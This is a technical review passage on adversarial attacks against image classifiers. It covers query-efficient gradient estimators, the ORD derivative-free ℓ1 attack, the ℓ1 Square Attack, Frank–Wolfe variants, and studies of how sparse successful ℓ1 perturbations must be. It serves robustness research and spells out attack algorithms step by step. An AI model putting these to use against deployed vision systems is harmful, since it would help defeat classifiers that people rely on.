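Recent work on gradient estimation aims to extract more information from each query. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces ZoAR, an estimator that reuses past queries. In attacks on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, ZoAR succeeded in 5.92 times fewer iterations than a plain random-direction estimator when both used the ZO-AdaMM update rule. The improvement was smaller with an update rule that already reduced the noise. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) adds an estimate of curvature. The plain estimator needed 1,629 iterations on average, and the paper reports that its method, ZoVH, was three times as fast without reusing queries and four times as fast with reuse.

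Both papers call this baseline "Vanilla ZOO", but it is the Nesterov–Spokoiny estimator, not the 2017 ZOO attack. They count iterations, and the number of queries per iteration can differ between estimators. They compare gradient estimators with one another, and their results show that reusing queries helps these methods, but not that it closes the gap to corner searches.

The networks named in these comparisons are convolutional, which particularly favours Square's block-shaped changes. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, so attacks may rank differently on them.

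## Building an ℓ1 attack from a few atoms

Under an ℓ1 limit, an attacker has only 2n atoms to choose from, and a few of them are enough if the loss is nearly linear. Cristofari and Rinaldi designed Optimize, Refine and Drop (ORD), a derivative-free solver for problems of this kind. It keeps a short list of atoms, adjusts how much of the budget each one gets, and tries to add new atoms one at a time. In their tests, ORD fooled every classifier by changing fewer than 3% of the coordinates. However, the tests used very few images and compared ORD only with general-purpose solvers.

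### The perturbation as a list of weights

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the atoms a₁, …, aₘ. Every allowed perturbation is a convex combination of atoms, so it equals Aw for some list of weights w. The attacker can therefore search over the weights:

minimise f(Aw) subject to w₁ + … + wₘ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

Here f takes the perturbation as its input, with x₀ held fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image, this replaces 3,072 coordinates with 6,144 weights, but a solver can leave out any atom with zero weight because it has no effect on the perturbation. ORD optimises only the weights of the atoms on its current list. If the list has ten atoms, the problem has ten variables, whatever the size of the image.

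### Shifting weight between two atoms

ORD adjusts the weights with an inner solver called DF-SIMPLEX. The weights must add to one, so the solver moves weight from one atom to another.

Each pass over the list starts by choosing a partner atom j whose weight is the largest, or at least a fixed fraction of the largest. The partner needs a sizeable weight because it has to give some away. For every other atom i, DF-SIMPLEX then does the following:

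1. Move a trial amount α of weight from j to i, and query the classifier.
2. If the loss has not fallen by at least cα², where c is a small positive constant, try moving α from i to j instead.
3. If either move works, lengthen it by a fixed factor, and keep lengthening as long as the loss stays far enough below its value before the move.
4. If neither move works, leave the weights alone and use a smaller α for atom i in the next pass.

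The required decrease, cα², stops the solver from accepting an endless series of negligible improvements. It still allows real progress, because a step of size α along a downhill slope of size s lowers the loss by about sα, which is more than cα² once α is small enough.

A pass over k atoms that finds no improvement takes at most 2(k − 1) queries. It takes fewer if some atoms have zero weight, because their weight cannot be reduced and the solver only tests increasing it. With ten atoms, the maximum is 18 queries. With all 6,144 atoms of a CIFAR-10 problem and the whole budget on one of them, a pass without improvement takes 6,143. Adjusting the weights therefore takes far fewer queries when the list of atoms is short.

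### Adding and removing atoms

ORD starts from a single atom and repeats three phases.

The optimise phase runs DF-SIMPLEX on the current list until the trial amounts reach a set tolerance and no move helps. The tolerance shrinks each round.

In the refine phase, ORD looks for a new atom by drawing unused atoms at random, without repetition. It tests each atom a by moving the current perturbation δ part of the way towards it, to δ + μ(a − δ). Frank–Wolfe takes the same kind of step, but ORD picks the atom by trial instead of estimating a gradient. It adds the first atom that lowers the loss by at least cμ². If no atom does, ORD reduces its minimum step size and returns to the optimise phase.

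In the drop phase, ORD can remove atoms that have zero weight. Cristofari and Rinaldi warn that removing all of them may be too aggressive, because an atom that is useless early on may help later. ORD therefore removes a zero-weight atom only if an estimated gradient suggests that moving towards it would not lower the loss. The estimate reuses the queries from the last pass of DF-SIMPLEX and needs only one more, at a point just outside the allowed set of weights.

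### A four-coordinate example

Take the loss

f(x) = (x₁ − 1.1)² + (x₂ − 0.9)² + x₃² + x₄²,

with an ℓ1 budget of 1. The atoms are ±e₁, ±e₂, ±e₃ and ±e₄. Suppose ORD starts with the whole budget on +e₁, at (1, 0, 0, 0), where the loss is 0.82. The list has one atom, so there are no weights to adjust yet, and ORD looks for a new atom. With μ = 0.5, the seven unused atoms give these values:

| Atom tried | Point tested | Loss |
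|---|---|---|
| −e₁ | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.02 |
| +e₂ | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.52 |
| −e₂ | (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | 2.32 |
| +e₃ or −e₃ | (0.5, 0, ±0.5, 0) | 1.42 |
| +e₄ or −e₄ | (0.5, 0, 0, ±0.5) | 1.42 |

Only +e₂ lowers the loss. ORD draws the atoms in random order and stops when it reaches this one, which takes four draws on average. If the step length μ had been 0.8 or more, even +e₂ would have failed, and ORD would have had to go through the atoms again with a smaller step.

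DF-SIMPLEX now has two atoms, +e₁ and +e₂, with a weight of 0.5 each. Suppose it first tries shifting 0.1 of the weight between them. Moving it from +e₁ to +e₂ gives (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) and raises the loss to 0.58. Moving it the other way gives (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and lowers the loss to 0.5. The solver then doubles this shift to 0.2, which raises the loss to 0.52, so it keeps the shift of 0.1.

The point (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) is the minimum over the whole ball, but ORD still tries the six remaining atoms, and none helps. The total is about 14 queries: one at the start, four to find +e₂, three to set the weights and six to check the other atoms. A forward-difference gradient for four coordinates takes five queries.

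### What the theorems guarantee

Cristofari and Rinaldi prove that if the loss has a continuous gradient and the tolerance of the optimise phase shrinks to zero, at least one limit point of ORD's sequence of perturbations is stationary. This means that no small move within the allowed set lowers the loss to first order. For DF-SIMPLEX on its own, every limit point is stationary.

They also bound the error when DF-SIMPLEX stops early. Suppose the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most L times the distance moved. If the solver stops at tolerance t with k atoms, the Frank–Wolfe gap over those atoms is at most

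2√2 (k − 1)(2L + c) t.

For the same L and t, this bound is about 680 times smaller with ten atoms than with 6,144.

Another theorem concerns the list itself. It assumes that the perturbations converge to a single point x*. After finitely many rounds, the list then contains no atom a for which

∇f(x*) · (a − x*) > 0.

Moving from x* towards such an atom raises the loss, and the atom has zero weight in every convex combination that equals x*. In the example, the gradient at (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) is (−1, −1, 0, 0). The expression equals 0 for +e₁ and +e₂, 1 for ±e₃ and ±e₄, and 2 for −e₁ and −e₂, so the list eventually contains only the two atoms that make up the solution. The theorem holds with or without the gradient check, as long as the error in the gradient estimate shrinks to zero.

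These results have limited relevance to an attack, which stops as soon as the label changes. The identification theorem does not give the number of rounds needed to clear the list or determine which atoms remain at a point where the attack has clearly succeeded. With a safety margin of zero, the attack loss is flat once a wrong class leads, so the gradient is zero and no atom satisfies the strict inequality. The loss is also not smooth where the runner-up class changes, and many networks have kinks of their own.

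### How many queries it takes to find an atom

Suppose k of the m unused atoms would lower the loss. If ORD draws them in random order, the useful atoms split the m − k useless ones into k + 1 groups: those before the first useful atom, those between each useful atom and the next, and those after the last. All these groups have the same average size, so ORD draws (m − k)/(k + 1) useless atoms on average before the first useful one. Counting the useful atom too, the average number of draws is

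(m + 1)/(k + 1).

For a CIFAR-10 image with one atom already in use, m is 6,143:

| Useful atoms | Average draws to find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 |
| 10 | 559 |
| 100 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 6 |

If no atoms are useful, ORD has to try all 6,143 to find out, and it may have to repeat this at each smaller step. One pass takes about twice the 3,073 queries of a forward-difference gradient, which covers both +εeᵢ and −εeᵢ with a single query.

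ORD therefore needs more queries to find useful atoms when the gradient is sparse. Suppose the budget is on a coordinate that has no effect on the loss. If every other coordinate has a non-zero slope, about half of the unused atoms help, and ORD needs two draws on average to find one. If only ten coordinates do, it needs 559. A short list of atoms still saves queries when ORD adjusts the weights.

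ORD also accepts the first atom that helps, which is usually not the best one. Suppose the loss is linear, its slopes all have different sizes, and ORD moves the whole budget to each better atom it finds. The rth best atom has probability 1/r of being used at some point, and finding a better one then takes 6,144/r draws on average. Summing 6,144/r² over r ≥ 2 gives about 3,960 draws to reach the best atom, more than it takes to estimate the gradient by forward differences. But reaching the best 1% of atoms takes only about 100 draws. If the slopes followed a normal distribution, any atom in that group would lower the loss by at least about 60% as much as the best one.

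ORD's random trials can therefore beat a full gradient estimate when many atoms are nearly as good as the best, but they do badly when the attack depends on a few particular coordinates. The calculation omits the queries used to adjust weights, and if the loss is curved, the attack may need several atoms at once.

### Why the method does not extend easily to the ℓ∞ ball

Cristofari and Rinaldi name ℓ∞ attacks as an application of their framework, but they test only ℓ1 attacks. Finding the atoms is harder for ℓ∞ attacks because they are the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, and a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² of them. ORD cannot list them all or try each one to confirm that none helps.

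The attack could still generate corners at random, without storing a list of them, by choosing a sign for each coordinate, but almost all of these corners are poor. Suppose the loss is linear and every slope has the same size. About half of a random corner's signs are right, so the effects of the right and wrong signs nearly cancel. Even the best of a million random corners would achieve, on average, less than 9% of the largest possible reduction in the loss. Combining the corners would not help in this linear case.

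The ℓ∞ corner searches avoid this problem by taking a corner they have already improved and changing one block of its signs at a time. ORD would need a similar rule for proposing atoms.

### Tests with growing numbers of atoms

Before attacking classifiers, Cristofari and Rinaldi tested ORD on 25 standard test functions over the convex hulls of randomly generated atoms. They began with n = 10 dimensions and a limit of 100(n + 1) = 1,100 function evaluations. They compared ORD with DF-SIMPLEX running on all the atoms at once and with four existing solvers: LINCOA, SDPEN, NOMAD and PSWARM. ORD's lead grew as the number of atoms increased.

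They attribute this to sparser solutions, and the share of atoms with zero weight did rise. The number of atoms in use, which follows from that share, rose as well:

| Atoms available | Share with zero weight | Atoms in use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.00% | 3.8 |
| 50 | 87.92% | 6.0 |
| 100 | 92.68% | 7.3 |
| 200 | 96.08% | 7.8 |

As the total number of atoms grew, the solutions needed only a few more of them, so they became sparser only as a percentage of the total. By Carathéodory's theorem, 11 atoms are always enough in ten dimensions. The larger total also gave the methods competing with ORD that worked with the weights more variables to handle.

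The comparison with DF-SIMPLEX is the most informative because both methods adjust weights in the same way, but only ORD works with a short list of atoms. ORD also did better on larger problems, with up to 500 dimensions and 20 atoms per dimension, where DF-SIMPLEX can make only about five passes over all the atoms before it uses up the allowed evaluations. ORD needed much more computing time, mainly because it estimates a gradient in the drop phase. In 500 dimensions, it took just under 490 seconds on average, against less than 3 for DF-SIMPLEX.

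The ℓ1 ball has only two atoms per dimension, near the low end of the range tested, where ORD had less of an advantage. A query limit of 100(n + 1) also allows DF-SIMPLEX about 50 passes over the atoms of an ℓ1 ball. Cristofari and Rinaldi did not include DF-SIMPLEX in their attacks on classifiers, so those tests don't show how much the short list of atoms contributed.

### Attacks on classifiers

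The attacks were untargeted and had the same limit of 100(n + 1) queries. The comparison included LINCOA and SDPEN, the two existing solvers that had done best on the test functions. LINCOA fits quadratic models under linear constraints and, like BOBYQA, is one of the Powell solvers in the *PDFO* package. SDPEN adds a penalty to the loss when a point violates the constraints.

| Classifier | Attacks | ORD | LINCOA | SDPEN |
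|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 100% | 77.5% | 30% |
| Network for handwritten digits | 10 | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| Residual network for CIFAR-10 | One image per class | 100% | Not run | Not run |

ORD was also much faster, averaging 1.48 seconds per attack on the digit network, compared with 1,126 seconds for LINCOA and 130 for SDPEN. Cristofari and Rinaldi left LINCOA and SDPEN out of the CIFAR-10 test because both performed poorly on problems of that size.

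The logistic regression test is easier than it looks. With two classes, log s₀ − log s* is exactly linear in the input, so a single atom is enough whenever any perturbation within the budget succeeds. A forward-difference gradient identifies this atom in n + 1 queries, a hundredth of the query limit. LINCOA still failed in nine of the 40 attacks and SDPEN in 28, which suggests that they were poor choices for this problem. The attacks are also less varied than they seem. Of the 20 datasets, 17 belong to two series, a1a to a9a and w1a to w8a, and each series consists of samples of different sizes from a single source.

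The network tests are a better guide to ordinary attacks, but they used only one image per class. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would succeed on all ten images about 6% of the time.

On average, the perturbations changed less than 0.7% of the pixels in the digit images, or about five out of 784. On CIFAR-10 they changed about 0.2%, which is six coordinates or two colour pixels, depending on which the percentage counts.

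The number of queries is harder to judge because Cristofari and Rinaldi say the CIFAR-10 attacks took a few simplex gradients, which could mean anything from several thousand queries to more than ten thousand.

### The budget and the range limit

Cristofari and Rinaldi selected ε from up to 20 candidates, and the selected values ranged from 0.0012n to 0.5059n across all the experiments. For a CIFAR-10 image, this range would be 3.7 to 1,554, while the usual ℓ1 budget is 12. The upper end would allow every coordinate to change by half its full range. The paper does not give the value for each experiment or explain what made one value better than another. A 100% success rate at a budget chosen this way shows that ORD works at some budget, but not that it works at one fixed in advance.

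The sparsity of the results partly resolves this concern. Each coordinate of a valid image can change by at most 1, so a perturbation that changes six coordinates has an ℓ1 norm of at most 6, whatever the value of ε. The average CIFAR-10 perturbation would therefore fit within a budget of 12.

Writing each coordinate as (1 + tanh ζᵢ)/2 keeps the image valid, but the ℓ1 ball around x₀ no longer has flat faces when expressed in terms of ζ. ORD needs an allowed set with a known list of atoms, and Cristofari and Rinaldi do not explain how they combined it with this substitution.

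They may have applied the ℓ1 limit to the change in ζ. Because (1 + tanh ζ)/2 changes at most half as fast as ζ, the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation would then be at most ε/2, which is within the original budget. But the attack would be solving a different problem, in which the amount of budget a change uses depends on the pixel's starting value. Increasing ζ by 0.5 raises a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.73, but raises a pixel at 0.9 by only 0.06. A pixel that is exactly black or white corresponds to an infinite ζ, so the attacker first has to move it slightly inside the range. If a black pixel starts at 0.000001, raising it to 0.5 uses 6.9 units of the budget. Measured in ζ, an ε far above 12 might not be excessive.

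The counts of changed pixels are valid either way, because a coordinate changes only if its ζ does.

### Comparison with specialised attacks

Other black-box attacks could already handle an ℓ1 norm, including the Frank–Wolfe attack of Chen and colleagues, which Cristofari and Rinaldi cite. ZO-ADMM, from *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019), has a version that minimises the ℓ1 norm directly. On MNIST digits it always succeeded, with an average ℓ1 norm of 10.5, but it changed an average of 465 of the 784 coordinates. Minimising the ℓ1 norm in a black-box attack therefore does not always produce a sparse perturbation. ORD changed only about five pixels on the digit images it was tested on, which gives an ℓ1 norm of at most about 5. The two attacks were tested on different networks and images, so this comparison is only suggestive.

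#### The ℓ1 Square Attack

Croce and Hein adapted the Square Attack to the ℓ1 ball within the valid range. Their version moves part of the budget from one area of the image to another. At each step it

1. picks two square windows of the same size at random positions;
2. clears the second window and moves its share of the budget to the first, along with some of any budget not yet in use;
3. spends this budget in the first window on a mixture of the existing changes and a fixed pattern, with a random sign for each colour channel;
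4. multiplies the whole perturbation by three and projects it exactly onto the allowed set;
5. queries the classifier, and keeps the result only if the margin between the correct class and the best wrong class has fallen.

The windows shrink as the attack proceeds, as in the ℓ∞ version. DF-SIMPLEX also moves budget, but only between two atoms, while one query of the Square Attack can test a change to a whole group of pixels.

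Step 4 makes the perturbation sparser. Suppose the budget is 0.8, the proposed perturbation is (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and each coordinate has enough room to change. Multiplying by three gives (1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3). The projection subtracts 0.5 from each entry and sets negative results to zero, leaving (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0). The perturbation still uses the whole budget but changes two coordinates instead of four. Croce and Hein report that this step makes the attack more effective.

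They tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 12 and a limit of 5,000 queries. They compared it with an ℓ1 adaptation of ZO-ADMM and with the Pointwise Attack, which was originally designed to change as few coordinates as possible. The table shows results for five of the 12 networks they tested, and includes their white-box attack, ℓ1-APGD, after 100 iterations. Each figure is the share of all images that the network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

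| Network | No attack | ZO-ADMM | Pointwise | ℓ1 Square | ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ1 attacks | 87.1% | 86.3% | 79.7% | 71.8% | 61.3% |
| Trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 82.1% | 77.5% | 72.7% | 63.5% | 49.7% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 89.1% | 85.9% | 70.5% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 88.7% | 69.3% | 57.6% | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| Defence that hides useful gradients | 79.4% | 78.5% | 36.2% | 20.2% | 41.4% |

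The ℓ1 Square Attack outperformed the other two black-box attacks on all 12 networks. ZO-ADMM usually found a perturbation that fooled the network, but couldn't reduce its ℓ1 norm to 12 within 5,000 queries. The white-box attack was stronger than the Square Attack on every network except the one with masked gradients, where the Square Attack had an advantage because it doesn't use gradients.

The Square Attack fooled between 18% and 75% of the correctly classified images, depending on the network. These rates are well below ORD's 100%, but the test was much harder because every network had some kind of defence, the budget was the same for all of them, and the query limit was about a sixtieth of ORD's on CIFAR-10.

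The Square Attack was less effective on larger images. On ImageNet, with ε = 60 and the same query limit, it reduced the accuracy of a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks from 61.9% to 23.9%, but it reduced the accuracy of a network trained against ℓ2 attacks only from 56.6% to 50.2%.

#### Later tests of ORD

Independent tests of ORD are hard to find. Croce and Hein did not include it among the black-box attacks they compared with their own. Ughi and colleagues also left it out of their comparison of derivative-free attacks, which came a few months after ORD first appeared but used an ℓ∞ limit. Based on their results, they recommended testing any new algorithm against the best existing ones in a variety of settings. ORD has not been tested this way on classifiers.

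Such a test would be easy to set up, since Cristofari and Rinaldi's *Optimize, Refine & Drop (ORD)* provides free code and describes its use for black-box attacks. A direct comparison would run ORD and the ℓ1 Square Attack on the same networks, with ε = 12 and 5,000 queries per image. ORD could not try all 6,143 unused atoms even once within that limit, so it would have to succeed with the atoms it happened to draw early.

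## Whether successful ℓ1 attacks need to be sparse

ORD fooled classifiers by changing only a few coordinates, but white-box tests on undefended networks suggest that a good ℓ1 attack does not have to be sparse. When no coordinate could change by more than an eighth of its range, ℓ1 attacks had to spread their changes over more coordinates, but they succeeded almost as often. Where absolute figures exist, these perturbations were still concentrated on less than 3% of the coordinates. Results on defended networks are more mixed.

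### Three claims about sparsity

The statement that ℓ1 attacks are sparse can mean three things:

- At least one successful attack within the budget changes few coordinates.
- The perturbation that minimises the loss changes few coordinates.
- Every successful attack within the budget changes few coordinates.

In this example, the image has four coordinates, the ℓ1 budget is 0.4, and the loss is 1 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂ − 3δ₃ − 2δ₄. The attack succeeds when the loss is negative. The last column shows the results for a more confident classifier, whose loss starts at 1.5 instead of 1.

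| Perturbation | Loss, starting at 1 | Loss, starting at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.2 | 0.3 |

With a starting loss of 1, the minimiser is a sparse attack that succeeds, but changing every coordinate equally also succeeds. With a starting loss of 1.5, changing every coordinate equally fails, and any successful attack must change the first coordinate by more than 0.3, over three quarters of the budget. It can still change the other coordinates slightly, so its support may be large even though most of the change is in the first coordinate.

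The two columns differ in how much budget the attacker has to spare. Under a linear loss, putting the whole budget on one coordinate lowers the loss by ε times that coordinate's slope, while spreading it evenly over k coordinates lowers the loss by ε times their average slope. A larger budget therefore lets the attacker succeed with shallower slopes.

A curved loss can have a dense minimiser and still allow a sparse attack. If the loss is 0.5 − √δ₁ − √δ₂ − √δ₃ − √δ₄ for non-negative changes, the perturbation (0.4, 0, 0, 0) succeeds with a loss of −0.13, although spreading the same total evenly, as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), lowers the loss further to −0.76.

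There is good evidence that sparse attacks exist. Imtiaz and colleagues made Inception-v3 return a randomly chosen label on every test image by changing at most 600 of each image's 268,203 coordinates. Their attack limits the number of changed coordinates, not the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, which could be as high as 600.

### Measuring how spread out a perturbation is

The size of the support counts a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 0.3. Shirian and colleagues use a measure that gives more weight to large changes, the effective support:

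S = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²,

where ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes. If k coordinates change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, S equals k. If the changes are unequal, S is smaller than the number of changed coordinates.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, use two other measures, both of which are higher for sparser perturbations. The Hoyer measure is a rescaled version of the effective support:

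(√n − √S) / (√n − 1).

It equals 1 when a single coordinate changes and 0 when all of them change equally. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, sorts the sizes of the changes from smallest, c₁, to largest, cₙ, and computes

1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ/‖δ‖₁) · (n − k + ½)/n.

These measures can rank the same perturbations differently. Suppose perturbation A changes one coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3 and 100 others by 0.001 each, while perturbation B changes ten coordinates by 0.04 each. Both have an ℓ1 norm of 0.4.

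| | Changed coordinates | Effective support | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 1.8 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0.960 | 0.997 |

A is sparser by effective support and the Hoyer measure, but B is sparser by the number of changed coordinates and the Gini index, which is more sensitive to small changes.

### Sparsity that comes from the solver

Some solvers produce sparse perturbations regardless of the loss, so a sparse result does not show that the attack needed to be sparse. For example, under an ℓ1 constraint, a Frank–Wolfe attack that starts from a zero perturbation adds at most one coordinate to the perturbation's support per step.

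Suppose the loss is (δ₁ − 1)² + … + (δₙ − 1)² and the ℓ1 budget is 1. The minimiser changes every coordinate by 1/n. With the standard step lengths, Frank–Wolfe moves all the way to one atom, then two thirds of the way to a second, then halfway to a third, and so on. It always picks a coordinate it has not changed yet, because the loss is steepest along those. After ten steps it has changed ten coordinates, even if the minimiser changes 3,072.

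Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found steepest descent under an ℓ1 limit very inefficient because it changes only one coordinate per iteration. They designed SLIDE to change every coordinate whose slope is above a chosen percentile. SLIDE outperformed both steepest descent and an earlier Frank–Wolfe attack, so updating one coordinate at a time made those attacks weaker.

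ℓ1-APGD, which makes its updates sparser as it runs, regularly resets their size to two thirds of the number of coordinates that the best perturbation so far has changed. Croce and Hein expect the strongest perturbations to lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, but they offer this as a likely property and do not prove it. Since such points are hard to reach directly, one version of the attack spends 30% of its iterations with three times the budget and another 30% with twice the budget before returning to the real limit.

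### Frank–Wolfe attacks with tiny budgets

*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, a preprint from December 2025, compared several Frank–Wolfe variants under ℓ1 limits. One version adds momentum. Another uses away steps, which can take weight off an atom that is no longer useful. The CIFAR-10 tests used all 10,000 test images and budgets of 8/255 to 64/255. These were the results for a ResNet-56 network at the largest budget:

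| Attack | Steps | Accuracy after attack | Average coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.37% | – |
| Frank–Wolfe | 1 | 92.88% | 1.00 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 5 | 92.25% | 2.37 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 10 | 92.08% | 2.78 |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 10 | 92.13% | 2.01 |
| Frank–Wolfe with away steps | 10 | 92.10% | 2.79 |
| Projected gradient descent | 10 | 94.19% | 2,956.77 |

After ten steps, plain Frank–Wolfe could have changed ten coordinates, but it had changed fewer than three on average. It must often have chosen the same coordinates again, so the loss also contributed to the sparsity.

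However, a budget of 64/255 is only about a quarter of one coordinate's range, and about 1/48 of the usual ℓ1 budget of 12. Over such short distances the loss is probably close to linear, and a linear loss increases most when the whole budget is spent on a single coordinate. The attacks also mostly failed. Plain Frank–Wolfe fooled the network on only about 2.4% of the images it had classified correctly, and the averages combine successful and failed perturbations. The results therefore show that concentrating a tiny budget is better than scattering it, but they are weak evidence about what successful attacks look like at larger budgets.

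The tests on a Vision Transformer are even less informative. The accuracies and coordinate count for ten steps of plain Frank–Wolfe are identical to those for ResNet-56, which is probably a copying error. Among the other rows, the strongest ℓ1 attack reduced accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%. On handwritten digits, three steps against a logistic regression model changed an average of 1.01 coordinates, as expected for a nearly linear loss.

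### Capping the change to each coordinate

Shirian and colleagues tested more directly whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes to a few coordinates. They kept the ℓ1 budget ε fixed and added a cap, c, on the change to any one coordinate:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and x₀ + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The valid range already caps the change to each coordinate at 1, and the tests used lower caps that decreased in stages from 64/255 to 2/255. An attack that uses its whole ℓ1 budget of 4 has to change at least 32 coordinates with a cap of 32/255, and at least 510 with a cap of 2/255.

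They ran three white-box attacks on six undefended networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for 18 settings in total. The attacks were ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, which searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Each ran for 100 steps, with a budget of 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet. The capped attacks kept their original objectives and update rules but used an exact projection onto the smaller allowed set.

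For each setting, Shirian and colleagues selected the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. These are six of the 18 results:

| Network | Attack | Selected cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Increase in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ1-APGD | 16/255 | 96.04% | 92.65% | 146% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.80% | 88.60% | 46% |
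| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FMN | 16/255 | 95.98% | 92.29% | 187% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ℓ1-APGD | 2/255 | 97.38% | 98.26% | 1,032% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.03% | 84.99% | 743% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 63.50% | 67.25% | 649% |

The selected cap was at most 32/255 in all 18 settings, with a median of 8/255. The median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest change fell by 80% and its effective support nearly tripled. Because the selection rule guarantees at least 95% of the original success, the small caps are a more useful result than the 97%. When Shirian and colleagues required 99% instead, the median cap rose to 32/255 and the highest to 64/255.

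#### How dense the capped attacks were

A small support can triple and still be small. To compare absolute values fairly, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation and ran the uncapped attack on the same image, using the capped perturbation's ℓ1 norm as the budget. The median effective supports, with their share of all coordinates, were:

| Network | Attack | Without cap | With cap |
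|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ1-APGD | 37.2 (1.2%) | 90.2 (2.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 38.1 (1.2%) | 55.1 (1.8%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ1-APGD | 215.2 (0.14%) | 1,769.5 (1.2%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SLIDE | 502.3 (0.33%) | 980.5 (0.65%) |

The capped perturbations were much more spread out, but most of the image still changed very little. For ℓ1-APGD on CIFAR-10, the largest 5% of entries (154 coordinates) accounted for almost 99% of the total change. These results are evidence against the idea that an attack needs a few very large changes, but they do not show that an attack could spread its budget over the whole image.

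The strongest example of a dense attack is on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet. There, ℓ1-APGD succeeded more often when the change to each coordinate was capped at 2/255 than without the cap. Under that cap, it would have to change at least 510 coordinates, about 17% of the image, to use its full budget.

#### Clipping a finished attack

Clipping the largest changes after running an ordinary ℓ1 attack would be a simpler but misleading test. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, clipping finished perturbations reduced the success rate of ℓ1-APGD to 46.7% and that of FMN to 3.8%. With the cap enforced throughout the search, both attacks succeeded on about 92% of images.

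Clipping probably hurt FMN more because FMN looks for the smallest successful perturbation, so removing part of it can make the attack fail. A particular sparse attack can therefore depend on its large changes even when a more spread-out attack would also work.

#### Why the success rates need care

Tightening the cap shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, so a perfect attack would never succeed more often under a tighter cap. The attacks tested sometimes did. On the ImageNet ViT, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without the cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation it found under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped search missed many successful perturbations. At the selected cap of 4/255, it succeeded on 67.25% of images, which is more than without the cap but only 85% of the best rate in the series.

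A similar discrepancy appeared on ResNet-50, where ℓ1-APGD with one run per image succeeded 4 percentage points more often under a cap of 64/255 than without one. Taking the best of five runs reduced the gap to 2 points. The cap may help this attack search more effectively within a limited number of steps, but it may not do the same for a black-box method.

The selected cap also depends on the size of the budget. Shirian and colleagues repeated the tests with half the budget. The cap selected at the larger budget was tighter in ten settings and the same in the other eight. We would expect this from the four-coordinate example, since an attacker with more budget can rely on shallower slopes.

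### What changes on defended networks

Attacks could not be spread out as much on adversarially trained networks. Across the eight defended settings in the same study, the median selected cap was 64/255, eight times the median on undefended networks. ℓ1-APGD worked under a cap of 32/255 on a network trained against ℓ1 attacks, but on two transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap tested. SLIDE worked under caps of 64/255 and 4/255 on those two transformers, so the result depends on the attack as well as the network. Success rates were also low. For example, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on only 8.65% of images on the ℓ1-trained network, even without the cap.

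Tramèr and Boneh found one reason a defended network may require large changes to individual pixels. Their MNIST network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, had learned filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold of about that size. Since most MNIST pixels are black, changing one of them by less than the threshold has little or no effect. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 10 can raise at most 33 black pixels past 0.3, so it has to concentrate its budget on a small number of pixels. This mechanism is specific to images with many black pixels and may not explain the transformer results.

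Duhme and colleagues studied how adversarial training affects the sparsity of attacks. They attacked nine networks on four image datasets, limiting the perturbation's ℓp norm for values of p between 1 and 2. For each network and norm, they chose the limit that reduced accuracy to a third of its original value, so the attacks were about equally effective. After adversarial training on a mixture of these norms, attacks with p near 1 generally had to change more of the image, and on transformers they changed almost every pixel.

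They conclude that adversarial training is especially effective against sparse attacks. But an attack on a more robust network needs a larger ℓ1 budget to cause the same drop in accuracy, and because each coordinate must stay within the valid range, a larger budget has to be spread over more coordinates. The pixel count also includes changes too small to matter. The experiment shows that the attacks became denser, but not that a sparse attack with the same budget would have failed.

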